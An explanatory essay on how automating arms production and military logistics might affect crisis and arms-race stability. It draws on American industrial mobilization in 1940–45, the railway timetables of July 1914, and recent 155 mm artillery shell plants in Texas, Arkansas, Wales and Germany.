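# Automating Arms Production and Military Logistics: The Risks to Stability

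## Why factories and supply lines matter to war and peace

Military production is the making of weapons, ammunition and equipment. Military logistics is storing those things and moving them to the troops who need them. Force generation is recruiting or conscripting people, then training, equipping and readying the units they join. Armies have used machines in all of this work since the nineteenth century, and governments and arms makers are now bringing artificial intelligence into it.

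Most public argument about military AI concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, rather than the automation of arms production and logistics. Either can exist without the other, since a volunteer at home can build a drone that picks its own target, and a fully software-controlled plant can make artillery shells that contain no electronics. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than with a missile or a tank, and expects the larger long-run advantage to come from its use outside the military. If that is right, AI may change military power at least as much through factories and depots as through its use on the battlefield.

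Automation comes in two forms. In programmed automation, machines repeat preset steps without AI, such as a welding robot that lays the same seam in the same place each time. In AI-run production, AI plans, schedules or controls the work, whether or not people work on the line. For example, the AI might detect that a shipment of fuzes is late, move another order forward and reset the machines, while people still load the shells.

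The difference matters most when a design changes. American aircraft plants in the Second World War reached high speed by repeating a fixed model, but pilots kept asking for changes. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, the Army therefore sent finished planes to separate modification centers, which at their peak employed more than 45,000 people to fit armor, guns and radios. Software that replans the work as the design changes could in principle avoid much of this rework.

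### Surge and mobilization

A surge is a fast, time-limited rise in arms output that does not convert the civilian economy, such as adding shifts at an existing shell plant. Mobilization is a much larger effort that turns a country's money, people and industry into military power. Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, calls this strategic mobilization to distinguish it from operational mobilization, which deploys and sustains existing forces. The general staffs who put their armies on trains in July 1914 were carrying out operational mobilization. Detroit's car makers took part in strategic mobilization when they switched from cars to bombs and tanks in 1942.

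Harrison argues that mobilization depends on four things. Economic strength limits how much a government can spend on war, and the historical ceiling seems to be around 35 to 45 percent of national output; the United States reached 43 percent in the Second World War and Ukraine 37 percent in 2023. The workforce has to be large enough for both the military and the factories. Governments can expand it by loosening their rules, as the US Army did in 2006 when it began taking recruits with visible tattoos, minor medical issues and misdemeanor convictions. Industrial capacity includes raw materials, plant and the time a plant needs to raise its output. Political will determines whether leaders and the public accept the taxes, the draft and the disruption. Any of the four can limit mobilization, so Harrison warns against averaging them into one score.

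The United States has repeatedly recruited soldiers faster than it could arm them. Its military grew tenfold within months of the 1917 draft law, but American industry made only 10 percent of the artillery and tanks, and 20 percent of the aircraft, that American forces used in World War I. On the eve of World War II, some recruits trained with sticks in place of weapons.

Automation affects workforce and industry most directly. It may also affect political will if a war requires less of the public. Harrison suggests that automation's need for data centers could limit how far a force can grow.

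### How long American conversion took, 1940 to 1945

People tend to overlook how long American industry took to mobilize for the Second World War. Planners between the wars expected it to take 18 months, but it took several years, as Hacker (2025) shows in *Arsenal of Democracy*.

According to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), the War Department's six arsenals could make about a tenth of what a force of one million men would need. In 1938 Congress paid for "educational orders", small contracts that taught a firm to make a weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. The rifle maker Winchester estimated that its order saved a year.

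Large-scale funding began with the Munitions Program of June 1940. The Army could have put most of the money into existing plants, but it chose to build new ones, which Hacker describes as choosing mobilization over surge. An average shell-loading plant took nine months to build, and between 1940 and 1942 the government invested more than $14 billion in new factories of all kinds. Even so, deliveries of most munitions did not peak until late 1943 and 1944. Building new factories was therefore also a strategic decision, because American forces would not have the weapons to fight at full capacity until late 1943.

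Wanek gives several reasons why car makers moved more slowly. Before Pearl Harbor, officials could ask firms to convert but could hardly compel them. The firms had commercial interests to protect and no tooling for weapons, and the military kept changing its designs. The Roosevelt administration ended civilian car production only in February 1942. Chrysler was an early exception. Site work for its government-financed tank plant outside Detroit began in September 1940, and the first tank came off the line on April 24, 1941, according to WKAR's *First M3 Tank Rolls Out in Detroit* (2026). Mass production took longer. National output rose from 309 tanks in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, according to Gropman (1996), *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*.

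The clearest data series is for aircraft. The figures below come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official Army Air Forces tables. The right-hand column covers a single plant, which Ford set up to build heavy bombers using car-industry methods.

| Year | Military aircraft accepted | Bombers from Ford's Willow Run plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 0 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 0 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 24 |
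| 1943 | 85,433 | 1,291 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 3,991 |

Doubling time is how long output or a stock takes to double. Yearly aircraft output had a doubling time of about eight months from 1940 to 1942, but rose only 12 percent from 1943 to 1944. Growth was fastest while the economy had slack. Gropman counts 8.1 million unemployed Americans in 1940 and 670,000 in 1944, while war spending rose from under 2 percent of national output in 1939 to 40 percent. Employment at airframe plants grew from about 59,000 in January 1940 to 936,000 in November 1943 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 1944). Managers were also scarce, as the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later.

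The baseline is the United States in the Second World War, which took roughly three and a half years to get from its first big appropriations to peak output. It took that long even though it had idle workers, a huge car industry, abundant raw materials and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers.

### What stability means

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by moving first. Theatergoers with numbered seats have no reason to rush, because their seats will be there whenever they arrive. If the seats weren't numbered, the same polite people would start queuing hours early, each because the others might.

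Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to answer the other's build-up with a larger one. Without it, the two sides can behave like diners in a restaurant with hard walls, where each table talks louder to be heard over the others until everyone is shouting and no one hears any better. Carpets and curtains would absorb enough noise for one table to talk a little louder without the others having to raise their voices.

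In a commitment problem, a growing power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may prefer war now. Suppose two friends run a café on a handshake and split the profits evenly, and one is about to inherit enough money to open a bigger place across the street. Even if she sincerely promises to keep sharing, nothing will hold her to it next year, so her partner may do better to force a settlement while she still needs him.

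A window of vulnerability is a period in which one side is temporarily weaker and the other may see a chance to act. For example, a country is in such a window when it has used up its ammunition and has not yet finished its new plants.

### How automated production might make war likelier

Automation could do damage here in at least three ways. All three are hypotheses, and the American record offers some evidence for and against each.

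Automation might speed up arms races. How long a government can safely wait before responding to a rival depends on how quickly that rival can add weapons. In 1940, a government that saw a new plant being built had most of a year before the plant produced anything. If AI-run plants cut that to weeks, governments may start building weapons on suspicion, and if machines also build the machines, an early lead could compound. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which is simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more competing nations. Ordinary growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and a race means more than 10 percent. But automation makes weapons cheaper. Boeing's Seattle plant put 35,400 hours of labor into a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Two rivals could race in numbers of weapons while their spending grows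 at an ordinary rate, so stocks and doubling times need tracking too. The hypothesis is more plausible if each side's output rises soon after news of the other's, and rises faster where plants are more automated. It is less plausible if explosives, minerals or money limit output regardless of what the machines can do.

Automation might also remove the labor constraint, the limit placed on war by the number of workers and soldiers and their power to refuse. This limit applied even in the Second World War. Gropman reports that by June 1943 a third of West Coast shipyards were behind schedule and every production center there was short of workers. Workers struck despite no-strike pledges. Local draft boards refused to carry out an order to reclassify men in nonessential jobs, and Congress never passed the national service law that Roosevelt asked for in 1944 and 1945. A government that had automated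 plants and needed few soldiers might not have to bargain in this way.

Assembly lines let wartime aircraft firms hire unskilled workers and cut the labor hours in each plane, but the industry's workforce still grew perhaps sixteenfold because the government wanted so many more planes. Harrison makes a similar point about uncrewed aircraft, which in American experience need as many people as crewed ones. Head counts at the final assembly plant will therefore be misleading. Better evidence that war depends less on people would be falling employment across suppliers, maintenance and transport together, or a strike or failed draft that no longer slows a war down.

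Automation may also make crises more dangerous. If a state can convert its industry or deploy its forces very quickly, its rival has less time to work out why it is doing so and more reason to act before it finishes. Factories that can shift the military balance within weeks also become targets worth attacking on the first day of a war. Something similar happened more slowly around 1940, when Germany and Japan, as Hacker recounts, each sought a decisive victory before the Allies could mobilize. It is unclear whether speed makes war more likely, because quick conversion leaves less time for diplomacy but also shortens the period in which the converting state is weak. Archives could help answer this if they show leaders who acted early because they feared a rival's production or deployment schedule, or leaders who saw such a schedule and felt able to wait.

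### How the same capacity might keep the peace

The opposing case is that the capacity to produce arms deters war. Cynthia Cook's *Industrial Roadblocks* (2025), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a renewed understanding that "production is deterrence". On this view, an attacker who expects a long war against a better producer should expect to lose, and so should not start it.

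Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though the United States had far more industry, which is awkward for the argument that industrial capacity deters war. The United States had not yet built most of the weapons it could produce. Harrison draws the general lesson that capacity deters only if it is credible and offers an advantage over the particular rival, and that it may fail against an enemy who hopes to seize what he wants before mobilization is complete. On this view, faster conversion of factories to arms production would strengthen deterrence. If American factories had needed three months to convert instead of three years, the Japanese gamble would have looked much worse.

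Production capacity may also reassure the state that owns it. A government that can replace its missiles within weeks can absorb a first blow, so it has less reason to fire them before they are destroyed. It can also keep fewer weapons, and the United States did roughly that for most of its history. Congress authorized 80 soldiers for the Continental Army in June 1784, and after the First World War the active force fell from 2.9 million to around 250,000. A small army with industry behind it can't launch much of a surprise attack. But plants with room to expand stand half empty in peacetime, and the Pentagon pressed its contractors to consolidate in 1993 to reduce that waste.

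Measures that one state regards as insurance may look like a threat to another. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Scharre uses Robert Jervis's 1978 definition, which is that many of the steps a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others. Harrison wants visible peacetime investment in capacity because an enemy must know about the capacity to be deterred by it, but the enemy may respond by building factories too.

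Much then depends on what outsiders can see and how much warning they get. Dual-use industry, meaning civilian plants that can also make weapons or their parts, reduces both. International Silver of Connecticut made tableware before it made bazooka components and bomb casings. Portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything that leaves a factory gate, would have found only tableware there until the firm converted. The key measure in such a case would be breakout time, which is how long a state needs to go from permitted activity to a militarily important violation.

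The view that production capacity promotes peace gains support if a rival shelves an attack because it expects to be outproduced, or if a state with spare factories keeps smaller stockpiles and its neighbors arm less in response. It loses support if new factories lead rivals to build their own, or if states keep full stockpiles as well as spare factories.

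## Railway mobilization in July 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line that Derrick discusses in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. His claim made July 1914 the standard example of a logistics system driving a crisis. Historians have since rejected much, but not all, of it.

The crisis began on 28 June, when a Serb nationalist assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector and was allied with France. Britain was aligned with both but had not promised to fight.

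### How an army moved by rail

Continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform in peacetime. To prepare for war, they recalled reservists, matched them with horses and guns, and sent complete units to the frontier by train. People at the time called the whole process mobilization, though the first two steps were force generation and the last was operational mobilization. Stephen Van Evera explains in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) that an army could multiply its strength this way in two weeks.

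German planners reviewed their military timetable every year. According to *Railroads Mobilization*, they built it around a standard train of 110 axles that could carry 600 tons, with up to 40 men or eight horses in a freight car. Germany had 40 army corps. A single corps filled 6,010 cars in 140 trains and needed as many again for its supplies, according to Barbara Tuchman's count, quoted in *The railways of August 1914* (2014).

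For the first two days of mobilization, reservists rode ordinary passenger trains on the peacetime schedule, as Major F. During recounts in *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*. The main movement to the frontier ran from the evening of the fifth day to the fourteenth. Thirteen double-track lines led west, and a train crossed the Hohenzollern bridge at Cologne every ten minutes. By the middle of August the railways had brought forward more than two million men and 400,000 tons of material, according to *Railroads During Mobilization*. The system resembled programmed automation in that officers had fixed the movements in advance, but people carried them out.

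Russia needed a month or more to assemble its armies, at least twice as long as its enemies. *Railways (Russian Empire)* (Cvetkovski, 2014) counts 32 German and Austro-Hungarian rail connections to the Russian border against 13 on the Russian side. Austria-Hungary still had reason to worry, because its railways could send 153 trains a day to the deployment zones and Russia's could send 260 or more. Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* shows that Austro-Hungarian planners expected to fall further behind from the fifteenth day.

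### Why German mobilization meant an invasion of Belgium

German planners expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Because they expected Russia's army to assemble slowly, they meant to leave a small force in the east, beat France within weeks and then send the troops back across Germany by rail. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, drew up this plan in 1905 and 1906, and his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, revised it. The plan depended on Germany's head start, which would be shortened by any preparations Russia made before Germany began to mobilize.

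The invasion route ran through Belgium and past Liège, a fortified railway junction whose tunnels and bridges the Germans needed intact. German mobilization would lead Belgium to mobilize and immediately strengthen Liège, so Moltke concluded that he had to take it by surprise. Units of the standing army would attack at once, long before the reservists had reached the front.

Russia could mobilize and hold its troops at the border, at least for a while, but Germany had no plan for doing so. Moltke's staff kept the planned attack on Liège so secret that, according to Van Evera, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg did not know of it and Kaiser Wilhelm II may not have.

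### The decisions of 24 July to 4 August

On 24 and 25 July Russia's ministers resolved to stand by Serbia even if it meant war, and they ordered preparatory measures that would shorten a later mobilization. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilized near the Russian border without Russian intelligence noticing, and the Russian command did not want to be caught off guard again. France began its own preparations on 25 July. Russia tried to hide its measures, but by the afternoon of 27 July German intelligence had concluded that Russia was getting ready.

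Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia announced that it would mobilize the next day against Austria-Hungary alone, which was meant as a warning that did not threaten Germany. Russian generals then told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that they had no plan for a partial mobilization, and that improvising one would disrupt the railway schedules so badly that a general mobilization could not follow. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization, but that evening he changed his mind and ordered a partial mobilization instead.

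Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing until he learned of its partial mobilization. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. But Moltke urged the Austrians that same day to mobilize, because every hour of delay gave Russia a longer start. Meanwhile, Sazonov persuaded the tsar to return to general mobilization, and the order went out at 6 p.m.

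Sazonov seems to have thought that Russia could mobilize quietly, but the army put up red call-up posters around St. Petersburg, and the German ambassador took one to the foreign ministry. Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July, ordered its own preparatory measures at 1 p.m., and sent ultimatums to Russia and France.

On 1 August Germany declared war on Russia, and Germany and France both ordered full mobilization. A telegram from the German ambassador in London then suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east instead. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the Kaiser would get "a disorganized mob of armed men" with no arrangements for supply. The General Staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment in 1913. Within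 hours it became clear that London had made no such offer, and the western deployment went ahead.

German troops entered Luxembourg that day. Germany declared war on France on 3 August. On 4 August its army crossed into Belgium, and Britain entered the war.

### War by timetable, or war by doctrine

Told in this order, the events fit Taylor's account rather well. Russia's generals said they could not mobilize halfway, Moltke said he could not turn his army around, and the Russian order overtook Bethmann's attempt to restrain Vienna fifteen hours after he made it. Tuchman similarly wrote that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

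Van Evera accepts that the schedules mattered but argues that the staffs drew them up under the influence of a "cult of the offensive", the belief across prewar Europe that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, found the same bias in French, German and Russian war planning. If a small lead in numbers lets one side overrun the other, then losing a day is a disaster, leaving a frontier unguarded risks invasion, and a partial mobilization looks reckless. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, reasoned this way when he told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed answering German preparations.

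Machine guns, barbed wire and, in Van Evera's view, railways favored the defender, though the general staffs believed the attacker had the advantage. He argues that if the staffs had understood this, they would have written limited plans for single frontiers, and the war might have stayed in eastern Europe.

Van Evera thinks that Russian and German officers exaggerated how hard it would be to change the railway schedules. He suspects that the Russian staff avoided preparing a plan for partial mobilization because it feared that civilians might use it. He also doubts that Russia's general mobilization was necessary to bring on the war, because Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization.

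### Did the leaders know what they were doing?

Marc Trachtenberg goes further in *New Light on 1914* (2017), a collection of essays by Robert Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues. He argues that Russia's leaders knew their preparations might provoke Germany, since otherwise they would have had no reason to conceal them. They also knew that Germany's plan depended on moving faster than Russia, and they prepared in secret partly to spoil it. On this view, the powers mobilized to gain an advantage over each other and understood the danger.

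Russia's general mobilization cut diplomacy short, according to an argument that Trachtenberg calls powerful and largely correct. But he adds that military measures had also prompted that diplomacy. Bethmann put pressure on Vienna only after he learned of Russia's partial mobilization, when the danger of war had become real to him. If Trachtenberg is right, removing the threatening preparations would have prevented the mobilization that cut diplomacy short, but it would also have removed much of the pressure for a settlement.

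The other contributors think he is too kind to Germany. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a localized punishment of Serbia, which would make the exact sequence of mobilizations a distraction. Stephen Schuker holds that in France and Russia the desire for an early war was largely confined to soldiers with little political power. In *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, the game theorist Frank Zagare concludes instead that Germany and Austria-Hungary went ahead because they expected Russia to back down. These writers disagree about who was to blame, but none of their explanations depends on leaders losing control of railway timetables.

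Earlier crises also count against the strong form of Taylor's thesis. Europe had railways and mobilization plans during the Moroccan crises of 1905–6 and 1911, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–9 and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and diplomacy prevented a general war each time. Austria-Hungary even mobilized in 1912 without setting one off. The timetables can help explain how quickly events moved in the last days of July, but they cannot explain why this crisis got that far.

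Railway construction may have done more harm than railway scheduling. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years and was building strategic lines toward Germany. The Kaiser reportedly thought the new railways were preparations for a war that could start in 1916. In *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), Francis Gavin describes Germany's advantage in speed as a "wasting asset" that it might prefer to use while it lasted. The foreign secretary later recalled that Moltke had asked in May 1914 for a policy aimed at provoking war soon. Bethmann later conceded that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive.

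Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt. That is a fair criticism of their judgment, but a commitment problem doesn't require hostile intentions. Russia could not credibly promise not to use its new strength, and German leaders could tell from its building program roughly when they would no longer have a good chance of winning a war. A program of new arms factories could have the same effect on a rival.

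### When logistics makes a crisis more dangerous

The case suggests that a logistics system can undermine crisis stability under three conditions: speed gives an advantage, leaders cannot alter the plan midway, and preparation looks like attack. Historians can check each condition in other crises.

Whether speed gives an advantage depends partly on how long one side can prepare before the other notices and responds. Van Evera's figures allow a rough estimate of that time for 1914.

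| Secret measure | Ordered | First reports in Berlin | Berlin sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian preparatory measures | Overnight, 25–26 July | Early on 26 July | 4 p.m., 27 July |
| Russian general mobilization | 6 p.m., 30 July | Late on 30 July | 11:45 a.m., 31 July |

Governments usually detected signs of a major secret step within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days. Van Evera estimates that moving first could gain a country at most two to four days. Leaders thought a lead of one to three days mattered, though Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, at one point seemed content for Germany to mobilize two or three days after Russia because Germany would still finish sooner.

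If automation let an army deploy in five days instead of fifteen, a two-day lead would be a much larger share of the deployment time, and a rival that needed two days to notice and decide might respond too late. Better surveillance would reduce this danger by helping the rival notice sooner. But the importance of a lead depends on strategy. In 1914 a few days seemed crucial because the general staffs wrongly believed they could win quickly, and the war lasted four years.

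Automation could help most with the inability to change the plan midway. Working out a new timetable by hand for thousands of trains took months, whereas AI planning tools might have offered the Kaiser an eastern deployment the same evening. They could not have created supply depots in the east, and they would have helped little if the officers in charge had decided, as the Russian staff may have, that political leaders should not have the option. A useful test is whether a leader can order a different deployment once the first has begun, and how many days of delay that would cause. Paul Ham observes in *War by train timetable* that stopping the trains was difficult but "not technically impossible", and that the real obstacle was the fear that the enemy's trains would keep running.

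Whether preparation looks like attack depends mostly on strategy. Germany's railways could have carried its army to the frontier and left it there, but the decision to seize Liège at once made German mobilization an attack. Automation can blur the difference by compressing the visible steps between calling up troops and using them, so that a rival has fewer chances to see where the preparations stop. It does not create a plan for stopping if the generals have not made one. In 1914 even the civilian chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not expect to stop at the frontier. He said that if Russia mobilized, Germany would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning.

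## Automated shell plants in Texas and Wales

Making new weapons takes much longer than moving armies that already exist, as the general staffs did in 1914. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several Western governments and arms makers have tried to speed up production with robots. The 155 mm artillery shell is a good test of these efforts. It is a 33-inch steel cylinder packed with TNT, and armies have fired similar shells for a century, so complex electronics cannot explain a slow start.

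American plants were making about 14,000 artillery shells a month when the war in Ukraine began. According to White's *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (2026), Ukrainian gunners were firing about 8,000 a day, so a month of American output would have lasted them less than two days. The US Army set out to raise production to 100,000 a month by October 2025. It spent $4.5 billion on the shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026).

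A shell passes through two kinds of factory. A metal parts plant turns a block of steel into a hollow body, and a filling plant loads the body with explosive, then assembles and packs the round. Robots have had quite different results in the two.

### Where the extra shells came from

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) gives the best public count of the results. In March 2026, five months after the deadline, the Army was getting 36,000 rounds a month. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) includes the inspector general's figures for the four plants that were supposed to make the shells' steel bodies.

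| Metal parts plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

All the extra shell bodies therefore came from the three older plants. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that the inspector general credited the rise to expansion and modernization at the metal parts and filling plants. The century-old Scranton plant uses a forging method that dates from the Korean War. It is still 20,000 a month short because of trouble upgrading its equipment, so modernizing a running plant is slow too.

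The three working plants made 46,000 shell bodies between them, 10,000 more than the number of finished rounds, which suggests that filling or delivery was also holding some shells back. But the inspector general, quoted in Army Times (2026), called metal parts "the limiting factor" in reaching the goal of 100,000.

Monthly US shell output rose from 14,000 to 36,000 in four years, a doubling time of about three years. American aircraft output doubled every eight months between 1940 and 1942. The comparison favors the earlier effort, because the United States was then converting its whole economy and since 2022 has attempted only a surge. Still, the national total gives no evidence that robots have made arms production fast.

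*New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* (Urbaniak, 2025), an article on the Army's website, reported a nearly fourfold increase in shell production since 2022, but seven months later the inspector general found an increase of about two and a half times. A rival that planned against the announced 100,000 shells a month would have overestimated output by 64,000. Replacing the more than three million shells the Army has sent Ukraine would take about seven years at the March 2026 rate and two and a half at the planned rate.

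### How the Army came to buy the Mesquite lines

In 2022 General Dynamics, one of the largest American arms companies, was the only firm making 155 mm shell bodies in the United States. That fall its ammunition division proposed to the Pentagon that it buy a production line from Repkon, a Turkish machine maker that had never held a Pentagon contract, though it could have bought more machines of the kind it used at Scranton. This account comes from ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company, the Army, the Pentagon and the White House.

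Repkon specializes in flow-forming. In the Scranton method, giant presses do most of the shaping while the steel is very hot. Repkon added a step in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes and rolls the metal outward. The company's selling points were that the same equipment could make shells of several calibers and that it had a line ready to ship.

Repkon had designed that line for the M107, an older shell. The Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier, uses a different steel and flies about six kilometers farther. Four former officials of the Army and General Dynamics told ProPublica the equipment had never made an M795. Repkon said other countries were using its machines to make the M107, but it would not let the Americans see those lines, citing its customers' privacy. Staff who went to Turkey inspected machines but never saw a complete line at work.

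The Army went ahead through a series of decisions that each saved time:

- It placed the first order in November 2022 without competition, as a task order under an existing contract for running the Scranton plant.
- It used undefinitized contracts, which let a company start work before the two sides have settled the terms. Congress had loosened the limits on these in December 2022 for purchases related to Ukraine.
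- It ordered three lines, although General Dynamics had pitched one.
- It did not require the company to show first that the equipment could make an M795 from start to finish. The Army told ProPublica that formal testing was impossible before the machinery was in place.

Army officials described the project to the inspector general as a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity". They expected adapting equipment already on the market to be quicker than waiting for new M795 machines. The Army's contracting command defended the award in a reply that Altman quotes, saying that senior officials and lawyers approved the plan, Congress received notice, and nobody raised concerns with it at the time.

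The Army's haste is easier to defend than the size of its order. Ukraine needed shells in late 2022, and a proven line would also have taken time to obtain. But the Army committed to three lines before anyone had made an acceptable shell by flow-forming the new steel. A single line would have tested the process for perhaps a third of the money.

### What failed on the line

When the plant opened on May 29, 2024, General Dynamics had already missed a first article test, in which a factory shows that sample products meet the buyer's specification. Twelve former workers described to ProPublica what happened next. General Dynamics says their account "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances" but did not specify any errors when asked. According to the inspector general's report, the company maintains that it met or exceeded its requirements.

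The most basic failures were in shaping the steel. The flow-forming machines often cracked the metal they were meant to stretch. The presses botched nearly every shell and needed regular blows from a sledgehammer to work at all. Another machine, meant to give the shells smooth noses, twisted some of them into swirls. The most obvious possible cause is the switch to a newer shell and a different steel. The inspector general reported that this adaptation caused significant challenges but redacted the examples, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the steel and how much from badly built or badly adjusted machines.

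The robots' arms moved 1,800-degree steel blocks into and out of a machine that periodically threw up columns of fire. The arms became drenched in oil and caught fire, and one blaze melted a robot's cables and put it out of action for a week. Other robots swung into machine tools and safety fences or dropped steel five feet to the floor. Conveyor belts broke, automated carts got lost, and some safety gates failed to stop the machines when people came near. The cabinets that held the drives for critical machines regularly reached 140 degrees, and an outside inspector warned that the heat would make the drives fail.

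General Dynamics did not fully control its own factory either. Five former employees said that Repkon refused to share passwords for important equipment. Workers sometimes saw a machine start moving and realized that someone in Turkey was operating it, and they eventually tore out hardware to cut the connection. The Army says it has no evidence of sabotage or spying. Still, a foreign supplier's ability to operate an arms plant from abroad is a weakness that plants with old presses don't have.

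When each machine on a production line feeds the next, failures compound. If a shell goes through ten steps and each step succeeds nine times in ten, only about 35 percent of shells come out right (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Mesquite's presses alone succeeded far less often than nine times in ten. So few shells reached the inspection stations that the workers had little to do, and managers first restricted their phone use and then banned their crossword books.

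General Dynamics began missing milestones within seven months of the first order. It missed the completion dates for the first line in November 2024 and the second in April 2025, then missed another first article test in June 2025. Public statements lagged well behind these delays. In September 2024 the Army's acquisition chief said there had been "no major delays" to the 100,000 goal. By August 2025, when the Army halted work on two of the three lines, the company had missed eight deadlines.

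The inspector general put the plant's cost at $469 million, and the Army later gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million. The plant has not produced a usable shell. The Army kept the contracts because, according to a former official, General Dynamics would have fought a termination in court for years. The Army says it will recover money through discounts on later orders.

### The 2026 reboot

The Army let work resume on April 3, 2026, and kept a $591 million contract in force, according to Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026). Bloomberg reported in June that the company would put in its own money and end the partnership with Repkon (*General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant*, 2026). General Dynamics is replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like those in Scranton.

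Its new partner is Deterrence, a three-year-old California company that promises "autonomous manufacturing systems that learn, adapt, and scale in real time". If Deterrence delivers on that promise, Mesquite might become an example of AI-run production. The automation that failed there was programmed rather than AI-run. Software that detected the steel cracking and changed the settings might have helped, though it could hardly have fixed machines that were wrong for the job. Deterrence has never held a Pentagon contract, and former Mesquite workers are baffled by its plans.

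The Army now expects Mesquite to run two lines and make 20,000 shell bodies a month, starting in 2027, and wants other suppliers to provide 9,000 more a month by December 2028. Together with the 71,000 that the three older plants should reach, this would meet the original target of 100,000 a month three years late. The inspector general was not convinced, because the Army had not explained how a plant that had made no acceptable shell bodies would reach the new rate.

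### Robots that fill shells

General Dynamics seems to have had more success with robots in Camden, Arkansas, where it opened a filling plant in April 2025, two years after construction began. Urbaniak recounts that an Army contracting officer who toured the plant saw a fully automated process with "very few operators". The company had never filled this type of shell, but the Army gave it the technical data and sent people to check the work. Much of the difference is probably that Camden's robots carry out a step that other plants already performed, whereas Mesquite's served a process that nobody had shown to work on this shell. However, the 50,000 rounds a month that the Army quotes for Camden is planned capacity, and public output figures are lacking.

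Filling capacity is also growing elsewhere. A plant in Parsons, Kansas, will be able to fill 12,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. The filling plants missed their 2025 goal, but the inspector general expects them to reach 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. By then they could be able to fill far more shells than there are steel bodies available.

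In Britain, BAE Systems opened a filling plant at Glascoed in South Wales in late November 2026. *UK opens fully automated artillery melt-cast factory* (Thomas, 2026) and *BAE opens Britain's first fully automated shell factory* (Allison, 2026) describe a melt-cast process. The plant melts explosive, casts it into the shells, and cools them for final assembly. Robots and self-driving carts do the handling. BAE says the plant can run for many more hours because it needs few people, which is plausible given the danger of working with molten explosive.

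The main claim for the £180 million investment, which includes the plant, is that it raises Britain's capacity for 155 mm shells sixteen-fold. Allison cites a *Guardian* report that BAE had been making roughly 3,000 to 5,000 rounds a year. If that is the base, a sixteen-fold increase would bring output to 48,000 to 80,000 a year, or at most about 6,700 a month. That is less than a quarter of what the US Army wanted from Mesquite alone.

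BAE Systems' *Major breakthroughs in UK munitions production* (2025) promised the same sixteen-fold increase in April 2025, when the plant was due to start that summer. When the plant was more than six months late, BAE explained the delay by saying it had decided to double the capacity of the original design, yet the multiple is still sixteen. Perhaps the earlier figure already included the change, but outsiders can't check until BAE gives a number of shells. Glascoed still has to complete live trials before it can produce at scale, and is about as far along as Mesquite was in May 2024.

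### A German plant that delivers

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, has the best record among the new plants. It broke ground at Unterlüß in Lower Saxony in February 2024 and began test production about 15 months later, according to Fiorenza's *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*. At the opening in August 2025, Rheinmetall (2025) planned 25,000 shells for that year, 140,000 for 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* reported that the plant had made tens of thousands of shells for Ukraine in under a year. The plant is producing shells, but that figure is too vague to show whether it is on schedule.

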